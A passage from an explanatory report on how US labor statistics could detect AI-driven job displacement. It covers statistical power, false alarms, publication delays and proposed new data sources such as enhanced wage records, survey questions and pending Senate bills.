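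| 95% interval | −5.0% to +7.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% |
| Largest *q* the data allow | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| *q* under full conversion | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The largest possible *q* is above the benchmark in both comparisons, so neither can rule out full conversion. In the Budget Lab comparison, full conversion would have lowered exposed employment by about 4.6% relative to other employment (5.0 × 0.36 ÷ 0.39), which is just inside the interval.

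Both central estimates are slightly positive, and the intervals are equally compatible with exposed occupations having gained jobs, so these results aren't evidence that AI has eliminated millions of jobs. The Budget Lab comparison also narrowly misses the benchmark. One version, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, seemed to exclude full conversion when Meng and Chen ran 499 simulations, but not when they ran almost two million to reduce random error in the calculation.

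The result depends on several assumptions, including that every occupation responds to AI use in the same way and that, without AI, employment trends would have been unrelated to an occupation's exposure. Meng and Chen also chose some of their methods, such as which occupations to include, after seeing results.

The assumption about AI use may matter most. Meng and Chen had no data on hours of AI use by detailed occupation, so they assumed that hours rise in proportion to Massenkoff and McCrory's exposure score. Across 22 broad occupational groups, hours rise much less steeply than that, though this estimate is imprecise and may not apply to detailed occupations. If it does, exposed and unexposed workers differ less in their AI use than the model assumes, and the comparisons rule out even less.

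Meng and Chen also studied 686 occupations in the bureau's large employer survey from May 2022 to May 2025. Excluding full conversion in that survey, with the same central estimate, would require a standard error 51% to 64% smaller. That would take four to eight times as much data if errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data. Rising AI use should also make full conversion easier to detect, because it would then imply larger job losses.

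### False alarms

An analyst who lowers the threshold for a warning will detect smaller effects but raise more false alarms. Watching more statistics has the same drawback. If each of 12 independent series has a 5% chance of giving a false signal, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Suppose serious displacement begins in one year out of 20, and analysts check the 12 series once a year. Even if they never missed a real event, they would get about nine false alarms for every true one. To bring the overall risk of a false alarm back down to 5% a year, they would have to limit each series to about a 0.4% chance of a false signal. Effects would then have to be about a third larger to have the same 80% chance of detection.

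Labor market statistics are correlated because a recession moves most of them together. This makes an isolated false signal less likely, but one recession could trigger several "AI" alarms at once, and analysts might mistake them for separate pieces of evidence.

The Sahm rule is a well-known example of a good warning that failed. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for sending money to households early in a recession. It gives a signal when:

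latest three-month average unemployment rate − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 points

Averaging the unemployment rate over three months removes much of the monthly noise, and the Sahm rule, which uses this average, had matched every US recession since 1970. In July 2024 the average reached 4.13%, which was 0.53 percentage points above its low of 3.60%. This triggered the rule, but no recession followed.

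Sampling error does not explain this false alarm well, because July 2024 was one of the two months with a statistically significant rise in unemployment. Sahm warned at the time that her rule might be misleading. Immigration had been high and more people were entering the labor force than employers could quickly hire, so unemployment rose without the layoffs typical of a recession. Requiring statistical significance reduces false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a real change with a different cause, which are also the main danger in attributing job losses to AI.

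The Sahm rule would also be poor at detecting slow displacement. It triggers when the unemployment rate rises by half a percentage point, or about 850,000 people, within about a year. Chinese imports added at most about 0.06 points a year to unemployment, so they would never have triggered the rule on their own.

### Publication delays and the pace of AI

Even a precise statistic can arrive too late. METR, an AI evaluation organization, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The last column of the table shows how much time horizons would grow at that rate while analysts waited for each statistic.

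| Statistic | Detail about the jobs affected | Delay after the period covered | Growth in AI time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New unemployment benefit claims | State | 5 days | 1.03 times |
| Mass layoff notices | Employer and site | 2 weeks | 1.1 times |
| Unemployment rate and payroll jobs | Occupation in the household survey, industry in the payroll survey | 3 weeks | 1.1 times |
| Job openings, hires and quits | Industry | 1 month | 1.2 times |
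| ADP payroll study | Occupation and age, at ADP's customers | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| Job counts from unemployment insurance tax reports | Industry and county | 6 months | 3 times |
| American Community Survey | Occupation, age and college major | 9 months | 6 times |
| Official employment estimates by occupation | Detailed occupation and metropolitan area | About 12 months | 10 times |

The fastest official statistics have little detail about occupations. Berger's regular review of high-frequency indicators also covers Indeed's job postings and ADP's weekly employment figures, but job postings don't measure hires, and ADP's figures cover only its own customers.

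The official occupation estimates rely on even older data than the table suggests. The Congressional Research Service explains that each one pools three years of survey answers, so the estimates can measure changes only over three-year periods. The bureau collects the answers in six rounds, half a year apart, so the average answer is 15 months old by the month the estimate refers to, and more than two years old when the bureau publishes the estimate about a year later.

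The bureau also revises its first estimates. When it released the October 2026 payroll figures on November 6, it raised its estimates of job growth in August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). That revision was about half the gain of 165,000 jobs first reported for October.

Time horizons overstate how quickly the labor market is likely to change, because employers take time to adopt what AI can do. From late 2024 to mid-2026, AI's share of work hours grew by about half. At METR's current rate, time horizons would have grown about 32-fold over the same 18 months. Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar lag by occupation. In computer and mathematical work, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's use covered only 33%.

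But if adoption caught up quickly, the time needed to collect enough data would be a problem as well as publication delays. The household survey takes three weeks to publish, but one month of interviews is far too few to compare workers by AI exposure. If Meng and Chen's standard error for the unemployment gap shrinks with the square root of the number of months, analysts would need about ten months of data for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise. They would probably need more, because the survey interviews many of the same households repeatedly. At METR's rate, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold in those ten months.

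## What new data would shorten the delay?

To connect a lost job to AI, researchers need to know a worker's occupation, who employed her, whether that employer was using AI, and whether she was still working later. No US data source links all four facts for the same person.

| Source | Occupation | Employer | AI use | Later employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Yes | No | No | For up to 15 months |
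| Quarterly wage records | In a few states | Yes | No | Yes, in jobs that employers report |
| Census Bureau business surveys | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ADP payroll records | For most workers | Yes, without names | No | Only at ADP's customers |
| AI developers' usage data | Inferred from tasks | Rarely | Yes | No |

The Census Bureau could close part of this gap by linking its business surveys to a database it already holds, which is built from wage records and follows workers from one employer to the next. Beech reports that the bureau has not yet linked the two. Palagashvili (2026) ranks this link first among her priorities in *AI and the American Workforce*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee. It would let researchers check employers' own reports, in which about 95% of firms using AI say their total employment has not changed.

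The worker data arrive four to six months late and don't record workers' occupations. If a firm replaced ten programmers with ten salespeople, the change would look like ordinary turnover in the linked data.

### Occupation and hours in wage records

Every quarter, employers report each worker's name, Social Security number and wages to their state's unemployment insurance agency. The system covers about 98.5% of civilian wage and salary jobs, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Modernizing Employment Data Act*, a model law for states. "Enhanced" wage records also include the worker's occupation, hours or place of work. For *The case for enhanced wage records*, Evermore and Raderman (2026) interviewed officials in states thought to collect them. Ten states fully collect at least one of the extra items, according to Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The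 feds could, too*. Alaska has recorded occupations since the 1980s, originally to help train residents for oil and gas jobs.

The main advantage of wage records would be their scale. In an occupation with 200,000 workers, the CPS interviews only about 60 people a month. If AI eliminated a tenth of those jobs, the survey would count about six fewer workers, but chance alone often moves the count by seven or eight. Wage records would include nearly all 200,000, apart from the self-employed. Researchers could then group occupations by AI exposure, for example with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

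Wage records are slow to show layoffs. If an employer lays off a bookkeeper on July 10, her third-quarter record still shows some pay, so she disappears from the records only in the fourth quarter, and the national data for that quarter arrive between the following April and June. Recording hours would reveal the change one quarter earlier, because her hours would drop from about 520 in the second quarter to 60 in the third. A state could find out even sooner by analyzing its own records, which employers generally file within a month of the quarter's end.

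The extra items also contain errors. Officials told Evermore and Raderman that some businesses list every employee under one occupation, such as a hospital that codes its nurses and cleaners as doctors. Such errors make displacement look smaller. For example, a group of workers exposed to AI might lose 10% of its jobs while an equally large unexposed group loses none. If employers put a fifth of each group in the other category, the records would show losses of 8% and 2%, a gap of six points instead of ten. Some states are considering asking for job titles instead, which software could convert into occupation codes.

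Employers would have to fill in a few more fields on a form they already file. Companies that operate in many states, and the payroll firms that file for them, object mainly to having different rules in each state. On a podcast from the National Conference of State Legislatures, Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts a common format first among the improvements. State agencies would also have to pay for the change, and their federal administrative funding has fallen by a third since the mid-2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The agencies may want job titles to help them detect fraud, because a fraudulent claimant is unlikely to know the title.

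A state that starts recording workers' occupations in 2028 could follow workers from then on, but it could not measure earlier changes because it would have no figures from before ChatGPT. Alaska has those earlier figures, though its workforce is small and unusually dependent on oil.

Enhanced records would still leave out people who never start a job, and a move into freelancing could look like a job loss. Palagashvili found that self-employment without employees rose by 20% in the ten most AI-exposed occupations between 2022–23 and 2025, and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Some of these people may have lost jobs and others may have left by choice. She proposes a timely count of new businesses that are unlikely to hire anyone, which would help explain why some workers disappear from the records.

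### Following people after they leave work

Wage records show that people have left but not where they went. Linking the records to benefit claims would show where some of them went. State agencies already hold unemployment claims alongside the wage records, and the Social Security Administration identifies disability and retirement claimants by the same Social Security numbers.

Suppose 800 workers aged 55 and over normally leave an exposed occupation each year and do not reappear in another job, and one year 1,000 do. Of the extra 200, perhaps 30 claim unemployment benefits, 90 claim retirement benefits, 20 apply for disability insurance and 60 claim nothing. Unemployment claims alone would capture only 30 of them, while linked employment and benefit records would capture all 200 and show which benefits 140 of them had sought.

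This would be the most direct measure of hidden exits, and it would require nothing more from employers. The obstacles are privacy law and the need for agreements between Social Security and the states. Exits by people in their fifties without a disability would still go unexplained for years. A retirement claim does not show whether someone wanted to retire, so researchers would need to compare exposed occupations with others.

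Denmark already has most of such a system. Its statistical office uses a single identification number for each resident to join records of jobs, pay, education and benefits. Employers report pay and hours to the tax authority every month, and national counts of employees come out within about two months, compared with about six for the equivalent US counts. An occupation with the same share of jobs as the American one above would have only about 3,700 workers in Denmark, but because coverage is close to complete, the register would include nearly all of them. The CPS reaches about 60 workers in the American occupation.

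The Danish registers don't record AI use, though, so Humlum and Vestergaard also needed surveys. Registers can't show whether someone without a job wants one either, so Denmark still needs a household survey for that.

### The disagreement over JOLTS

In a letter to the statistical agencies, nine senators led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed that the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey ask for the occupations and wages of new hires and people who leave (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also want it to ask how many hires, job postings and layoffs are directly related to a business's use of AI.

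The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) opposes asking businesses about each worker in JOLTS, which currently asks for totals, such as the number of people hired that month. The survey would take much longer to complete, and more businesses might stop responding. Only 7,000 to 8,000 complete it each month, little more than a third of the workplaces in the sample. The think tank would rather Congress supported enhanced wage records, which could show hires and departures by occupation for almost every employer.

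The think tank has the better case on occupations, because 7,500 businesses are too few to measure hiring in most of them. But unlike wage records, JOLTS data come out within about a month and distinguish quits from layoffs. As a compromise, JOLTS could ask about only a few broad groups, such as office, sales and manual jobs. The senators' question about AI as a cause seems less promising, since employers often cannot or will not say why they laid someone off.

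### AI questions in household surveys

The Foundation for American Innovation suggests adding three monthly questions to the CPS: whether a person used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provides it. The results could appear with the jobs report, about three weeks after the survey week. Because the survey returns to the same households a year later, researchers could check whether people who used AI were more or less likely to still have a job than people who did not. The two groups differ in education and pay, so the comparison would not show whether AI use caused any difference in employment.

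The wording of the question would strongly affect the results. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function, and reported use rose from 10% to 17%. The think tank expects to update its own definition as new products appear, and each update could cause a similar break in the data.

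A longer annual supplement would include questions on how many hours AI saves and which tasks it has taken over. The most useful draft question for detecting displacement is whether AI has changed the size of the respondent's immediate team over the past six months. The answers could reveal jobs that an employer never refilled. They would miss teams that no longer exist, and workers may not know why a colleague was not replaced.

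None of these questions would fix the CPS's small sample. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025), signed by 42 economists and policy experts including Janet Yellen and David Autor, asks the Labor Department to enlarge the survey and raise its response rate. The sample last grew in 2001, from 50,000 households to 60,000. Doubling it would cut sampling error by about 29%. The survey would then have an 80% chance of detecting a monthly rise in the unemployment rate of 0.23 percentage points, rather than 0.32, but interviewing would cost roughly twice as much.

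The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth will begin following a new group of young Americans in 2027. Proposed questions cover their use of AI at school and work and their employers' policies on it. The survey would include people who never find a first job, but its results would come too late to give early warning. The previous group was aged 12 to 16 when recruited in 1997, and if the new one is similar, its oldest members will finish college around 2033. The questions nevertheless need to be ready for the first round, because nobody can accurately reconstruct years later how teenagers used AI.

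### Counting displaced workers more often

The Displaced Worker Supplement to the CPS is the only regular federal survey of job displacement itself. Every other January, interviewers ask people whether they lost a job in the previous three years because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position.

In recent rounds, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published the results of its displaced worker survey about seven months after conducting it. Because the survey runs every two years, a displaced worker takes 19 months on average to appear in the published figures: 12 until the next survey and seven until its results. An annual survey would reduce the average to 13 months, and a quarterly one to eight and a half. Publishing the quarterly results within two months would reduce it to three and a half. More frequent surveys would also rely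 less on memory, since people tend to forget older job losses.

Each extra round would take more of respondents' time, and the sample would still be small. If AI displaced 300,000 people, about 90 of them would be in the survey, which is enough to detect the displacement nationally but too few to compare many occupations. The supplement also cannot count jobs that employers never filled.

### Usage data from AI developers

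AI companies can see almost immediately how people use their products. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would create a voluntary program for developers and other businesses to share anonymized data on AI use at work. The government could use the data only for statistics, not to enforce regulations, and would normally publish results at least every six months.

Usage data shared by AI companies would quickly show which tasks people were starting to hand over to AI. If the companies used common definitions, the data could also correct for some of the differences between products that make current exposure scores unreliable. But participation would be voluntary, so the companies that joined might not be typical.

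Usage data also don't show whether anyone lost a job. Researchers could compare the data with wage records by occupation, but they probably couldn't match an AI customer to its own workforce if the data were anonymized. Linking the Census Bureau's business surveys to wage records would be a better way to match businesses that use AI to their workers.

### Action by December 2026

A statement accompanying the 2026 federal budget "encourages" the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effects, including job loss and displacement. The PREPARE Act would go further. Senator Jim Banks introduced it in December 2025, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it in July 2026, according to CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Like the layoff-disclosure bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

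The bill would require new questions about AI in the CPS and four other surveys within a year. Within 18 months, the Census Bureau would have to publish figures on how workers move between jobs, covering at least 15 occupations, or explain why this was impractical. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those figures might not appear until mid-2028. The bill authorizes about $53.5 million over five years, mostly for forecasts, prizes and developer data, but no new money for the survey questions or the figures on job moves.

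A second bill would protect and modernize JOLTS and the youth survey, according to Senator Mark Kelly's office (*Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact*). A House committee's draft budget for 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop common wage-record standards for the states.

The department is also setting up an AI workforce research hub to combine public and private data. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reports that an official said in April the hub would open to the public in "the coming months". In August, Beech still described it as planned.

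The statistical agencies may struggle to take on more work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau have both lost many staff, and experts expect that replacing those workers' expertise will take time (Heckman 2026, *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*). Neither agency had a permanent head when the nine senators wrote in March. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* argues that funding cuts are already making the labor bureau's statistics less reliable.

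The Bureau of Labor Statistics is moving its state-level JOLTS figures from monthly to annual publication, according to a Census Bureau notice carried by Newsroom America. Anyone comparing hiring in states with heavy and light AI use will have to wait up to a year for new figures from that survey, or use the Census Bureau's quarterly indicators, which arrive months late.
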